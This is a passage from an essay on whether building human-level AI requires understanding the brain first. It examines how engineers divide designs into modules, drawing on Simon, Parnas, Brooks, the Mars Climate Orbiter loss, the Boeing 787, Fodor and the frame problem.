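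A forecaster who expects human-level AI to come from brain emulation should therefore still watch the pace of neuroscience, but the useful signs are better measurements of cells and working copies of small animals' brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Progress may be slow partly because so few people work on the problem, as well as because it is difficult.

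## How a design is divided so that no one need grasp all of it

Engineers who design a machine of their own, instead of copying a brain, have to cope with how little any one person can understand, and they usually do it by dividing the work. As an argument against waiting for brain science, this runs:

1. A hard design can be split into parts.
2. Someone who knows only one part, and its interfaces with the others, can build that part.
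3. Parts that match their interface descriptions will work when someone puts them together.

Therefore a limit on what one mind can grasp is not a limit on what people can build.

Without the premise about putting the parts together, a team could finish every part and still have a machine that doesn't work. The premises also have to be true of the particular design. Many products show that people can build some things that nobody fully understands, but they don't show that people can build everything this way. The argument applies to human-level AI only if a design for it can be divided as the designs of those products were.

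Dividing a design also spreads the understanding of it among many people, but doesn't remove the need for that understanding. Each part must have someone who knows how it works, which is not true of Thompson's evolved circuit or of a trained neural network. But these people only need to understand their own machine, and none of them has to have studied a brain.

### The two watchmakers

The standard explanation of why division helps so much comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962). Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, observes that complex systems are often hierarchies, meaning that they consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems, and so on down to some lowest level. No part has to be in charge of the others. A book is a hierarchy in this sense, with chapters divided into sections, paragraphs, sentences and words.

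He then tells a story about two watchmakers, Tempus, who loses his shop, and Hora, who prospers. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep telephoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts that hold together by themselves. He joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he answers a call he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

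Suppose a watchmaker has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part, and an interruption forces him to start again. To assemble n parts, he must first assemble n − 1 and then add one more. If E(n) is the average number of steps this takes, then E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + 0.01 × E(n), which gives E(n) = (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01.

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblies to complete for each watch | 1, of 1,000 parts | 111, of ten parts each |
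| Chance of completing an assembly without interruption | About 43 in a million | About 90 per cent |
| Average steps for each completed assembly | About 2.3 million | About 10.6 |
| Average steps for each watch | About 2.3 million | About 1,170 |

Tempus therefore needs almost 2,000 times as many steps as Hora. Simon's figure is about 4,000. He compared how many attempts each man needs and how much work each loses in an interruption, which for Hora is about five parts. But Hora completes nine in ten subassemblies without interruption, and each of those takes all ten steps, so his average attempt takes nearly ten steps rather than five. Correcting for this roughly halves the ratio.

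Hora's advantage grows with the size of the product. A device with a million parts would take Hora about 1.2 million steps, while Tempus would need a number of steps more than 4,000 digits long.

Simon, who applies the story to biological evolution as well, warns against taking the numbers literally. The story also begins after Hora has a design whose subassemblies hold together when he puts them down. Inventing that design may well have been harder than assembling the watch.

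Another of his examples is closer to the work of finding a design. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief can set one dial at a time and needs only about 500. Both safes have ten separate dials, so the thief gains only from being able to tell that one dial is right before the others are. Similarly, a designer who divides a problem into parts needs a way to test each part alone.

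### Weak links between parts

Hora's subassemblies don't affect one another until he joins them. In most real systems, every part affects the others to some extent, and Simon's idea of near-decomposability describes when people can mostly ignore these effects.

He imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures vary widely between cubicles and between rooms. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature. Each room behaves nearly as if the others did not exist in the short run, and the others affect it only through their overall temperatures in the long run. Once the cubicles have evened out, one thermometer in each room is enough to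 follow temperatures throughout the building.

A table can make this exact by listing, for every pair of cubicles, how fast heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large numbers fall into square blocks, one for each room, and every number outside the blocks is zero or small. Simon calls any system with such a table nearly decomposable, and he cites a proof that such systems behave like the building. The table could also record messages between employees, with departments in place of rooms.

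An engineer who builds one part of a modular system can ignore most of what happens inside the other parts, and an interface needs to describe only what passes between them.

Simon admits that very few imaginable systems have this property. He thinks it is common among systems that exist, because those with stable subassemblies are the ones that have had time to evolve. But he allows that the world may look this way partly because complex systems without such a structure "escape our observation and our understanding". Some of his examples are also imperfect. Most industries depend heavily on only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them, so consumption has strong links with most of the economy. It also remains an open question whether the abilities that make up intelligence are linked weakly enough for intelligence to have this property.

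### One program, two divisions

A designer can partly choose a system's parts, whereas someone investigating a natural system has to find the parts it already has. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) shows how much depends on this choice by dividing the same small program in two ways.

The program makes an index from a list of lines, such as book titles. It produces every version of each line that one can get by moving words from the front to the back. *The Price of Tin* gives "Price of Tin The", "of Tin The Price" and "Tin The Price of". It then puts all the versions in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a title under any of its words.

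Parnas says most programmers would make each step of the work a module, a part that one person or team is responsible for. One module reads the lines into memory, a second makes the shifted versions, a third sorts them, a fourth prints the result, and a fifth runs the others in order. The modules are small, and their interfaces are well defined. But those interfaces are tables in memory, and the people writing the different modules have to know exactly how the tables are laid out.

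Parnas's alternative assigns each design decision that might change to one module, which hides it from the others. For instance, a line-storage module holds the text. Other modules can call a function to get, say, the third character of the second word in line five, but their programmers do not know how or where the text is stored. Parnas calls this information hiding. He then considers some decisions that a programmer might later want to reverse and works out which modules would have to change.

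| Decision that changes | Modules affected if each step is a module | Modules affected if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input only | Input only |
| Keeping all the lines in memory at once | Every module | Line storage only |
| Packing characters into memory four at a time | Every module | Line storage only |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of the lines themselves | Shifting, sorting and output | Shifting only |
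| Sorting everything before printing starts | Sorting and output | Sorting only |

Both versions work, and Parnas points out that their finished code could even be identical. They differ in what people must know to write or change the code. In the version divided by steps, a programmer must know something about input, shifting and sorting to understand the output module. Parnas judges that this version will "only be comprehensible as a whole", though he says the judgement is subjective. If he is right, people can divide a design into small parts with well-defined interfaces and still all have to understand the whole. Premise 2 of the decomposition argument is therefore false for some divisions and true for others, even when the product is the same.

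His own version also had problems. Its modules call one another so often that the program would run slowly without special tools for combining the code. He later decided that the interface for shifted lines revealed too much, because it fixed the order of the lines and so ruled out some reasonable designs. An expert on dividing programs thus drew one boundary badly even in a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two.

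### Design rules

In a larger project, somebody has to settle which decisions everyone must know about. The business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark call these decisions design rules. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, which is taken from their work, distinguishes hidden modules from visible ones. The designers of a hidden module can make their own decisions inside it without affecting anyone else's. A visible module contains the design rules, which the designers of hidden modules must follow so that their work fits together. In Parnas's program, the list of functions for obtaining text is a design rule, and the way characters are packed in memory is hidden.

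Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, give three purposes for dividing a design: to keep complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to help them deal with uncertainty. Division helps with uncertainty when nobody knows the best way to make a part, because several teams can try different versions and the project can keep the best one without redesigning everything else.

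IBM designed the connection points in its System/360 computers of the 1960s so that its own disk and tape drives would work with its processors. Other companies then made drives that attached at the same points, without IBM's permission. IBM had good reason not to explain the inside of its processors to these competitors, but they only needed to know the interfaces to build drives that worked.

But design rules seldom cover everything. *Does Modularity Coordinate?*, a paper on apps and the platforms they run on, argues that the rules leave room for interpretation, so people have to coordinate to settle what they mean. The more often they do this, the more each specialist has to learn about other people's parts.

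### From the transistor to the app

A single product can have many layers of this kind. A weather app on an Android phone relies on the work of at least the following people, few of whom could do one another's jobs.

| Specialist | What the specialist supplies | What the specialist can mostly ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineer at a chip factory | Transistors, with rules for their size and spacing | What any circuit will compute |
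| Circuit designer | Small standard circuits that do simple logic at a stated speed | The chemistry of the factory, and all the software |
| Processor designer | A chip that carries out a published list of instructions | The physics inside a transistor, and which apps people will install |
| Operating-system programmer | Linux, which shares memory and processor time among programs | How the processor carries out an instruction |
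| App developer | The weather app | Nearly all of the above, apart from the functions that Android provides |

Each layer has a description of what it does, so the people working on the next layer can use it without knowing how it works. Jonas and Kording analysed the 6502 microprocessor without such descriptions, which helps to explain why they recovered so little of its design.

The layers of a phone are not completely separate. A badly written app can heat the processor until it slows down, which affects every other app. Whitney (2011), in an engineering lecture at MIT, describes modular and integral designs as extremes, with all real systems in between. In a fully modular system, parts affect one another only at their interfaces and only in ways defined in advance. In an integral system, parts share functions and can interact where nobody defined an interface.

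An airliner is more integral than a phone app. Its millions of parts come from hundreds of suppliers, and the company that makes the seats needs only dimensions, loads and safety standards. But a heavier engine needs a stronger wing, a stronger wing adds weight, and the extra weight requires more thrust. Some people at the manufacturer therefore need to know how the parts fit and act together, which is called architectural knowledge.

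### Comparing Linux with Mozilla

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, found a way to compare how modular programs are. They recorded which parts of each program's code depend on which others and used these records to measure its structure. One measure is the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could reach, directly or through a chain of dependencies.

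Suppose a program has 100 files linked in a chain by 99 dependencies, with each file depending on the next. A change to the file at one end affects only that file, while a change to the file at the other end can affect all 100, so on average a change can affect about 50 per cent of the files. Now suppose the program still has 99 dependencies, but each file depends only on a single interface file. A change to the interface file can still affect all 100, but a change to any other file affects only that file, and the average falls to about 2 per cent.

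MacCormack and colleagues compared the Linux operating system, an open-source project written by programmers in many places, with the first version of the Mozilla web browser, which had begun as a company's proprietary product. Linux appeared more modular. Mozilla's developers then redesigned their program to make it more modular, and the new version was significantly more modular than either the old one or Linux.

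The researchers call their results exploratory, and the comparison between the two products is hard to interpret because a browser and an operating system do different jobs. Comparing Mozilla before and after its redesign gives better evidence, because it was a browser both times. Much of the tangle in the first version must have come from how people wrote it, not from what browsers have to do. That is a reason to hesitate before concluding that a task cannot be divided because its only existing solution is tangled, as the brain looks to many of the people who study it.

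Mozilla's developers had a large advantage because they already had a working browser and could find out which files depended on which. People building something for the first time can't check this, so their early guesses about where to put the boundaries between parts may be poor.

### Pencils and prices

Economists have made much the same argument about the whole economy. In *I, Pencil* (1958), Leonard Read, who founded an American free-market think tank, had a pencil tell its own life story to argue that no single person knows how to make one. The people who fell the cedar, mine the graphite and make the lacquer do not know how to do each other's jobs, and most of them never think about pencils.

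In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek had already explained how such people cooperate. He argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that nobody could collect it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people who use tin economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a profitable new use for the metal. The price works as a very narrow interface that passes on the one fact they need and hides the rest.

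The economist Richard Langlois (1999) connects the economic and engineering versions of the idea. He describes modularity as a very general set of principles for managing complexity. People avoid an "unmanageable spaghetti tangle" of connections, he says, by breaking a system into pieces that communicate only through standardised interfaces.

Prices convey less than an engineer's interfaces, though. A sawmill can learn from prices that pencil makers want more cedar, but the pencil factory has to specify how wide to cut the slats and how deep to make the groove for the graphite. Read's claim is also true only in the sense that nobody could make a pencil starting from a forest and a mine. The people who run the factory know how wood, graphite and glue go together to make one. Similarly, an AI company can buy chips and electricity without knowing how to produce either, but that doesn't show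 whether it knows how to turn them into human-level AI.

### The assumption that a workable division can be found

All of these examples are products that people had already managed to divide. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) says that writers on management had tended to recommend modularity without paying much attention to what makes a division appropriate. In the paper's simulation of how complex systems improve, designers who divided a system too little searched only modestly and settled too early on inferior designs. Dividing it too finely was a worse mistake, and made the designs go round in cycles and stop improving.

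Suppose the teams designing a phone's screen and its battery never speak to each other. The screen team sees power to spare and makes the screen brighter, while the battery team sees how little power the screen uses and makes the battery smaller. Next month each team discovers that the battery is now too small for the screen and reverses its own change, so the cycle can start again. Hiring more people and giving each a smaller part would only add more boundaries like this one.

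To avoid this, designers have to know which parts of the problem strongly affect one another, and they have usually learned this from earlier versions. IBM had been making computers for more than a decade before System/360. Parnas could list the decisions likely to change in his index program because programmers knew that kind of work, and his way of dividing the program had already been tried in a class project. The decomposition argument is therefore weakest for the first machine of a new kind, because its builders may have to try several bad divisions before finding a good one.

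Knowing the brain's parts might well help builders of human-level AI, since the brain is an earlier version of human-level intelligence and its division into parts is known to work. A defender of the brain-first argument could therefore say that builders should wait until neuroscientists have found those parts. But a machine that does the same job could be divided differently, as Parnas's two versions of one program were, and the brain's parts may suit an animal that had to evolve and grow better than they suit a team of engineers.

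## What someone must still know about the whole

No matter how engineers divide a machine into parts, someone has to choose the division and find out whether the parts work together. No one knows every part of a phone, but someone still needs to understand how it is designed.

People can know a machine, such as an office lift, in several ways. Someone who knew every detail could explain each bolt and each line of the controller's software. Someone who knows the architecture may not know how the motor is wound, but knows that a heavier cabin needs a heavier counterweight and stronger brakes. An inspector may know only that the lift carried its full load to every floor and stopped safely when the power failed. The pencil and the weather app show that people can manage without anyone who knows every detail, but not that they can manage without anyone who knows the architecture or without a test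 of the whole.

### Why extra people can make a project later

Frederick Brooks (not the roboticist Rodney Brooks) managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and then of their operating system, OS/360. More than 1,000 people worked on the software at its peak. It was late, cost several times the estimate and did not perform well until several releases after the first. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks explains what he thinks went wrong and offers a law that he admits is oversimplified: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

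One reason is that people have to talk to each other. Each of n people can pair up with n − 1 others. The product n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. Three people make 3 pairs, five make 10, and ten make 45.

Brooks gives the example of a job that should take three programmers four months, or 12 person-months. They take two months to do the work planned for the first. If they underestimated only that part, 9 person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two work, which leaves 7 person-months. Five people would need another 1.4 months to finish, so the project is late anyway. Brooks thinks it would finish at the end of the fifth month, as late as if nobody had joined. For that to happen, redividing the work and testing it for longer would have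 to take about 3 more person-months, a figure he does not calculate. The example therefore shows that newcomers help much less than a manager might hope. The law's stronger claim, that they do harm, depends more on his experience.

His formula for pairs applies when everyone's work has to be coordinated with everyone else's. Suppose each pair needs to talk for an hour a week and everyone works a 40-hour week. The last column of the table shows the same people in teams of five. Everyone talks to the rest of their team, and one representative from each team talks to the other representatives.

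| People | Pairs if everyone talks to everyone | Hours left for other work each week | Hours left with teams of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 180 | 180 |
| 10 | 45 | 310 | 358 |
| 20 | 190 | 420 | 708 |
| 30 | 435 | 330 | 1,050 |
| 40 | 780 | 40 | 1,384 |

Without teams, every newcomer after the twenty-first reduces the amount of work done. Teams solve most of the problem, but only if an hour of communication between representatives is enough. If a programmer in one team keeps needing facts that only someone in another team has, most of the hours saved are lost again. The saving therefore depends on someone having divided the teams so that people in different teams rarely need information from each other.

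### One set of ideas

In *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, a chapter of the same book, Frederick Brooks's own remedy is to have a few architects specify the system and let everyone else work out how to build it. He wants the specification to follow one set of design ideas, which he calls "conceptual integrity", even if the architects have to leave out good ideas that don't fit. He defines a system's architecture as the complete description of what its user deals with. This is narrower than architectural knowledge as defined earlier, which also covers how the parts affect each other out of the user's sight.

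Frederick Brooks learned this from a mistake on OS/360. The architecture manager had ten good people who could write the specifications in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. The control program manager had 150 people who would otherwise have had little to do, and he promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late, taking the same ten months the architecture team had asked for. He estimates that the lack of conceptual integrity then added a year to debugging.

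Nobody can check how the ten would have done, and he says that many factors went into the decision. The muddled design was expensive, but OS/360 still came into wide use. He still grew more certain over the years. Softpanorama's *Conceptual integrity* quotes him in 1995 as insisting that student teams of only four people choose a separate architect. Four people make just six pairs, so the burden of communication can hardly be the reason. He thought someone should be responsible for how the whole fitted together, even when everyone could talk to everyone.

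### The same parts, linked differently

If architectural knowledge matters, companies that understand a product's parts well should still struggle when the links between those parts change. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, looked for this among makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuits on silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask. They gathered data on every product these companies developed between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. Four times, a new generation of aligners used much the same component technology but made different interactions between components critical, and each time a new company took the lead.

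In 1973 Kasper Instruments had about half the market for contact aligners, which hold the mask against the wafer during exposure. Contact can damage the mask, so Kasper began selling a machine that could also hold the mask slightly away from the wafer. In the older machines, a mechanism separated the mask and wafer while the operator lined them up, and its precision hardly mattered. In the new machine, the same mechanism had to keep the mask parallel to the wafer and at exactly the right distance from it during exposure. How well it did this depended as much on its connections with the other parts as on its own design.

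Kasper's engineers modified the old mechanism only slightly. When customers complained of inaccuracy, the company mostly blamed errors in processing the wafers, which had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon brought out a machine with a much better mechanism, a team at Kasper examined it and called it "merely a copy" of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981. By 1986 Canon had made 67 per cent of all sales of this type of aligner, and Kasper had made 8 per cent.

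This is an imperfect test, because Kasper also failed to develop a sufficiently accurate mechanism, which is knowledge of a component, and changed its top management several times. GCA, a later market leader, fits the explanation better. Its engineers could push the component technology to its limits, but the company had organised them by component, and few were responsible for how the components interacted. They had great difficulty understanding why a rival machine from Nikon performed better. Henderson and Clark acknowledge that other factors also contributed to GCA's decline.

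One of their examples, from the car industry, also supports the opposite view. A carmaker's engineers used their traditional methods to design a bonnet in a new, thinner steel, and in testing it shook with the engine's vibrations. They found that the methods had always worked with ordinary steel, "although no one knew quite why". So the company had made good bonnets for years without anyone understanding the interaction that mattered. Its procedures contained the knowledge, and nobody needed to make it explicit until the material changed. But such procedures come from experience with earlier products, and the builders of a first human-level AI would have less of that experience.

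### Knowing more than one makes

Companies that buy parts from suppliers seem to need this knowledge too. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied aircraft-engine control systems and concluded that firms whose products combine many technologies need to know more than their own manufacturing requires. One reason is that the technologies develop at different rates, so a part that matched the rest of one engine may not match the next. The other is that some interactions can't be predicted and appear only in the complete product.

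Prencipe (2000) found that engine makers need to understand how components work inside to specify, test and integrate components that other companies produce. This qualifies the idea that an interface lets people ignore what is behind it. A company that made disk drives for IBM's computers could ignore the inside of the processor, but the people who decided what should pass between processor and drive presumably had to know a fair amount about both. Dividing the work saves specialists more learning than it saves the person who combines their work.

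### Failures between the parts

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter left Earth in December 1998 and disappeared on reaching Mars the following September. Lockheed Martin had built the spacecraft and ran its systems, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) worked out its course. The spacecraft used spinning wheels to control its orientation, and small thrusters fired occasionally to keep the wheels within their limits. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Ground software reported the size of each push in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software read the figures as newton-seconds. Since a pound of force is 4.45 newtons, it treated each push as less than a quarter of its real size.

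According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface description correctly specified metric units, but the programmers of the ground software did not follow it. It also appears that no one fully tested that software. The navigators had aimed to pass 226 km above Mars at the first closest approach. Later calculations put the altitude at 57 km, well below the minimum of 80 km that the orbiter could survive.

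The mistake about units was simple, but it went unnoticed for months because so few people knew how the mission fitted together. The orbiter's solar panel was lopsided, so sunlight kept turning the craft and the thrusters had to fire 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the craft over every day, but they dropped the plan and nobody told the navigators how that would affect the course. The navigators had not taken part in the main design reviews, and for a long time they did not know that the orbiter was calculating the thrusters' pushes itself, in the right units, and sending the results to Earth.

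They did notice in April 1999 that something was wrong with the figures, but they relied on email instead of the formal system for reporting problems. After the loss, they consulted the spacecraft's engineers on 27 September, and the error came to light two days later. *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter* quotes JPL's Tom Gavin as saying that "a single error like this should not have caused the loss". Preventing the loss did not require anyone to understand the whole spacecraft. A proper test might have been enough, or one engineer who knew both how often the thrusters fired and what the navigators did with the data.

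Boeing's 787 airliner is a less clear-cut case. Boeing outsourced much of the plane's development. Before the plane was built, The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003) reported that John Hart-Smith, one of Boeing's most eminent engineers, had warned in an internal paper that the company could lose its core intellectual assets if it outsourced too much. By January 2011 the 787 was three years late and far over budget, Peterson reported in *A wing and a prayer*. Jim Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, conceded in a talk quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing* that the company had given work to suppliers new to the technology without enough oversight.

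Others explain the delays differently. Zhao (2016), in *Risk Sharing in Joint Product Development*, argues that the risk-sharing contracts gave Boeing and its suppliers a financial reason to delay on purpose. If so, some of the lost time had nothing to do with anyone's understanding of the design. The industry analyst Aboulafia (2007), in *November 2007 Letter*, wrote that the biggest problems reported so far, a shortage of fasteners and the integration of the flight-control software, were unrelated to where suppliers were. This is a good argument against blaming distance, but integrating software means getting parts to work together, so his second example supports the view that somebody needs to understand how the parts connect.

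A more recent study, described in the University of Maryland's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026), blames Boeing's decision to become a "system integrator" for making coordination harder and straining the company's oversight of quality. Engine makers are system integrators too, and Brusoni and colleagues think the arrangement can work well for companies that keep knowing about more than they make themselves. Weak control of the whole made the 787 late and expensive, but Boeing still built it, and airlines now fly it.

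The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better management could prevent every failure of this kind. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems have so many hidden interactions that several small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next with little slack, people can't work out what is happening in time to stop it. His main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

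Steve Eppinger, a professor at MIT, has a similar view of the battery failures that grounded the 787 in 2013. In MIT Sloan's *Will risk result in reward for Boeing's Dreamliner*, he attributes the plane's troubles less to the new technology than to its place in a highly complex system. Perrow's argument is a serious reason to worry about the safety of complicated machines, but a much weaker reason to think nobody can build them, because engineers did build the reactor at Three Mile Island and it generated electricity before the accident.

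### How much understanding is enough

An architect's picture of a machine can be far simpler than the machine. In an example Frederick Brooks takes from his colleague Gerrit Blaauw, the architecture of a clock is its face, hands and winding knob. A child who has learned to read a wristwatch can read a church clock, whatever is inside it. Similarly, IBM built about nine quite different computer models to one architecture, System/360. The picture can also outlast the architect. The builders of Reims cathedral kept to the essentials of one man's plan for eight generations.

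The child, however, could not build a clock. Builders also need to know which hidden interactions matter, though that list may also be short. Kasper's engineers mainly needed to know that the gap between mask and wafer now had to be exact, and that the other parts affected it. This is easy to state, but they had no reliable way to pick it out in advance from all the facts that didn't matter.

Testing can make up for some of this lack of foresight. The carmaker's engineers did not predict that the bonnet would shake, but they found out before the car went on sale. Brooks set aside half of a software schedule for testing and only a sixth for writing the code, partly because parts that work alone can interact in unexpected ways. He also warned that the number of combinations to test grows very fast as parts are added. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so testers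 need some idea of which combinations are likely to cause trouble. They must also be able to try again after a failure. A programmer can rerun a faulty program the same day, but NASA had one orbiter and one chance to put it into orbit around Mars.

Some working systems have no overall designer. Nobody planned the whole internet, and nobody plans a market. Engineers did design the rules by which the internet's networks exchange data, but those rules require little of each network. If a packet gets lost, the sending computer can send it again. A market tolerates failure too, since other bakers can usually supply the bread when one goes bankrupt. These systems work without an overall designer because their parts depend on one another loosely and people can correct mistakes as they go. A team building a machine for a particular job can't assume that its parts will tolerate one another's failures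 so well.

Parts that match their interface descriptions will therefore work together, as the decomposition argument assumes, only if those descriptions cover all the interactions that matter. The builders will usually have to test the whole to find out whether they do. Dividing a design means that nobody has to understand all of it, but somebody still has to find a sound way to divide it.

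## Whether intelligence itself divides into parts

People who set out to build a mind could build separate parts, such as one for language and one for planning, and then join them. They could also divide only the work. The staff of an orchard share out watering, grafting and pest control, but nobody makes a tree's roots and leaves separately. An AI project might likewise have many specialists working on one undivided system.

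The difference matters to the brain-first argument, because only builders who divide the mind need to know its parts beforehand.

### Minds made of simpler parts

The best-known case for dividing the mind is Minsky's "Society of Mind" theory. Nielsen explains in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* that Minsky thought human intelligence comes from many simple and very different processes, which he called agents. In one of Minsky's examples, a child builds a tower of blocks using an agent for building, which calls on an agent for adding a block, which calls on others that find a block, pick it up and put it down.

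Dennett used a similar idea to answer an old objection, that anyone who explains a mind by smaller minds inside it must then explain those. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he argued that the explanation ends if the smaller minds at each level are stupider than the ones above. A chess program, for example, needs a part that lists the legal moves, a part that scores the resulting positions and a part that picks the best score. The last part only has to compare two numbers and keep the larger, over and over, which a simple circuit can do.

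Dennett's argument shows that a whole can be intelligent when none of its parts is. A builder also needs the mind to be nearly decomposable, so that each part can be made separately. A brain would fit Dennett's description even if nobody could build any part larger than a neuron separately from the rest.

Evidence from brain damage is more useful to someone building AI. People who lose their speech after a stroke may still be able to add, compose symphonies and play chess, according to Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*. That would be hard to explain if speech and chess used all the same machinery. But this evidence can also mislead. Antikythera's *Ourselves* quotes the lobotomists Freeman and Watts, who found the neurological effects of cutting into the frontal lobes "surprisingly slight" and wondered what the lobes contributed to normal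 life. Many of their patients became apathetic or could no longer look after themselves, which a test of reflexes and movement would not reveal.

### Thought that can draw on anything

The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that some of the mind is modular. In a familiar illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and knowing that they are equal, even from measuring them, doesn't change how they look. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that general thought works differently, because any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other, as when a detective clears a suspect using a fact about the tides.

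AI researchers had already met a version of this difficulty, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. A program that reasons in logic about its own actions needs statements of what each action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, its programmers might have to write nearly 100,000 of these statements, such as "painting the door does not move the kettle". Logicians later found compact ways to say that things stay as they are unless something changes them. But philosophers were interested in how a thinker picks out the few facts that matter, and that problem remained unsolved.

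Dennett illustrated the frame problem in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew where the bomb was but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along. Its designers build another robot that works out the consequences of its plans, and the bomb goes off just after this one finishes proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They tell the next robot to ignore whatever is irrelevant, and it sits outside the room listing the thousands of things it has decided to ignore.

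Modules would not have saved these robots. Suppose one module handles wagons and another handles bombs. The crucial fact, that the bomb is on the wagon, concerns both. With 1,000 subjects there are 499,500 pairs, and nobody can say in advance which will turn out to be connected.

Fodor concluded that the more widely a mental process draws on what a person knows, the less anyone understands it. His argument counts strongly against assembling general thought from sealed modules. It can't rule out building a general thinker, because brains somehow produce general thought.

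In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, in which the mind's modules work mostly on their own but can broadcast information to all the others. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) illustrates the lack of such a workspace with a computer that may pinpoint its owner's location on a map in one window but be unable to enter the address in the tax software in another.

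The computer scientist Stanley Franklin tried to build a machine on Baars's plan. Scientific American reports that the machine missed information when it was distracted, so it was as bad at multitasking as people are. A workspace only gives the modules a way to share facts. Something still has to choose which facts to broadcast, and the frame problem is about that choice.

### Sharing out the work before anyone knows the parts

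Rodney Brooks made fun of hasty divisions of intelligence into parts in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He imagined flight researchers from the 1890s travelling by time machine to spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. They go home convinced that flight is possible and begin copying the seats and the double windows. Having heard that Boeing employs thousands of people, they split into specialist groups that rarely talk to one another. The seat group makes its frames of solid steel, reasoning that weight can't be a problem for such a big aircraft. Everyone gives up aerodynamics because none of the passengers they asked knew anything about it.

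The steel seats would meet any reasonable interface description, since they hold a passenger and bolt to the floor. But they are too heavy to be useful, because the weight of each part affects the whole aircraft, and someone who has only sat in the cabin wouldn't think of that. Brooks believed that AI researchers had made the same mistake when they relied on introspection to divide intelligence into perception, planning and so on.

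His own robots had layers that each ran from sensing to acting. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it to explore. He got each layer working before he added the next. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a creature without concepts could cope with fairly sophisticated surroundings, but thought there was a limit to how far it could go. Doing a chemist's or a lawyer's job is presumably beyond that limit.

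Nearly twenty years later, Thórisson (2009) made a similar complaint about hasty divisions in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I*. He wrote that academics had split AI by possible application, with little guidance from theory. The pieces suited a student or a small team who needed a result within a few years. But someone then has to combine the results, and separately developed solutions can rest on incompatible assumptions.

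Thórisson had spent a decade trying to combine them. One of his systems was a radio-show host that learned, while talking to people, not to interrupt them. Another let Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children. His systems had up to about 80 modules, most of them only a few pages of code. They worked, but each module needed its data in a particular format, so a system could not reorganise itself as it learned. Attention and learning were even harder because they have to operate across the whole system and cannot be confined to one module.

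He wanted AI systems to write their own code and organise their own architecture. His evidence comes mainly from projects of his own, and he admits that readers may find two examples too few. But Kurshan (2023) saw the same gap, and in *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach* still called the integration of separately developed abilities an open problem.

A bad division can last because of how people organise themselves around it. In a 1968 article reprinted in Softpanorama's *Conway law*, the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. If two parts of a system exchange information, their designers must have agreed on an interface, so each link in the design matches a link between designers. An organisation will therefore struggle to find any design that links parts whose designers don't communicate.

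Conway gives the example of a research company that assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) for the COBOL language and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. This is an anecdote, and *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article because he had not proved his thesis. The argument also covers only the links that designers intend, so it would miss an interaction like the one between Kasper's mask mechanism and the rest of its machine. Still, it suggests why separate research communities for vision, language and planning would keep producing separate programs for each.

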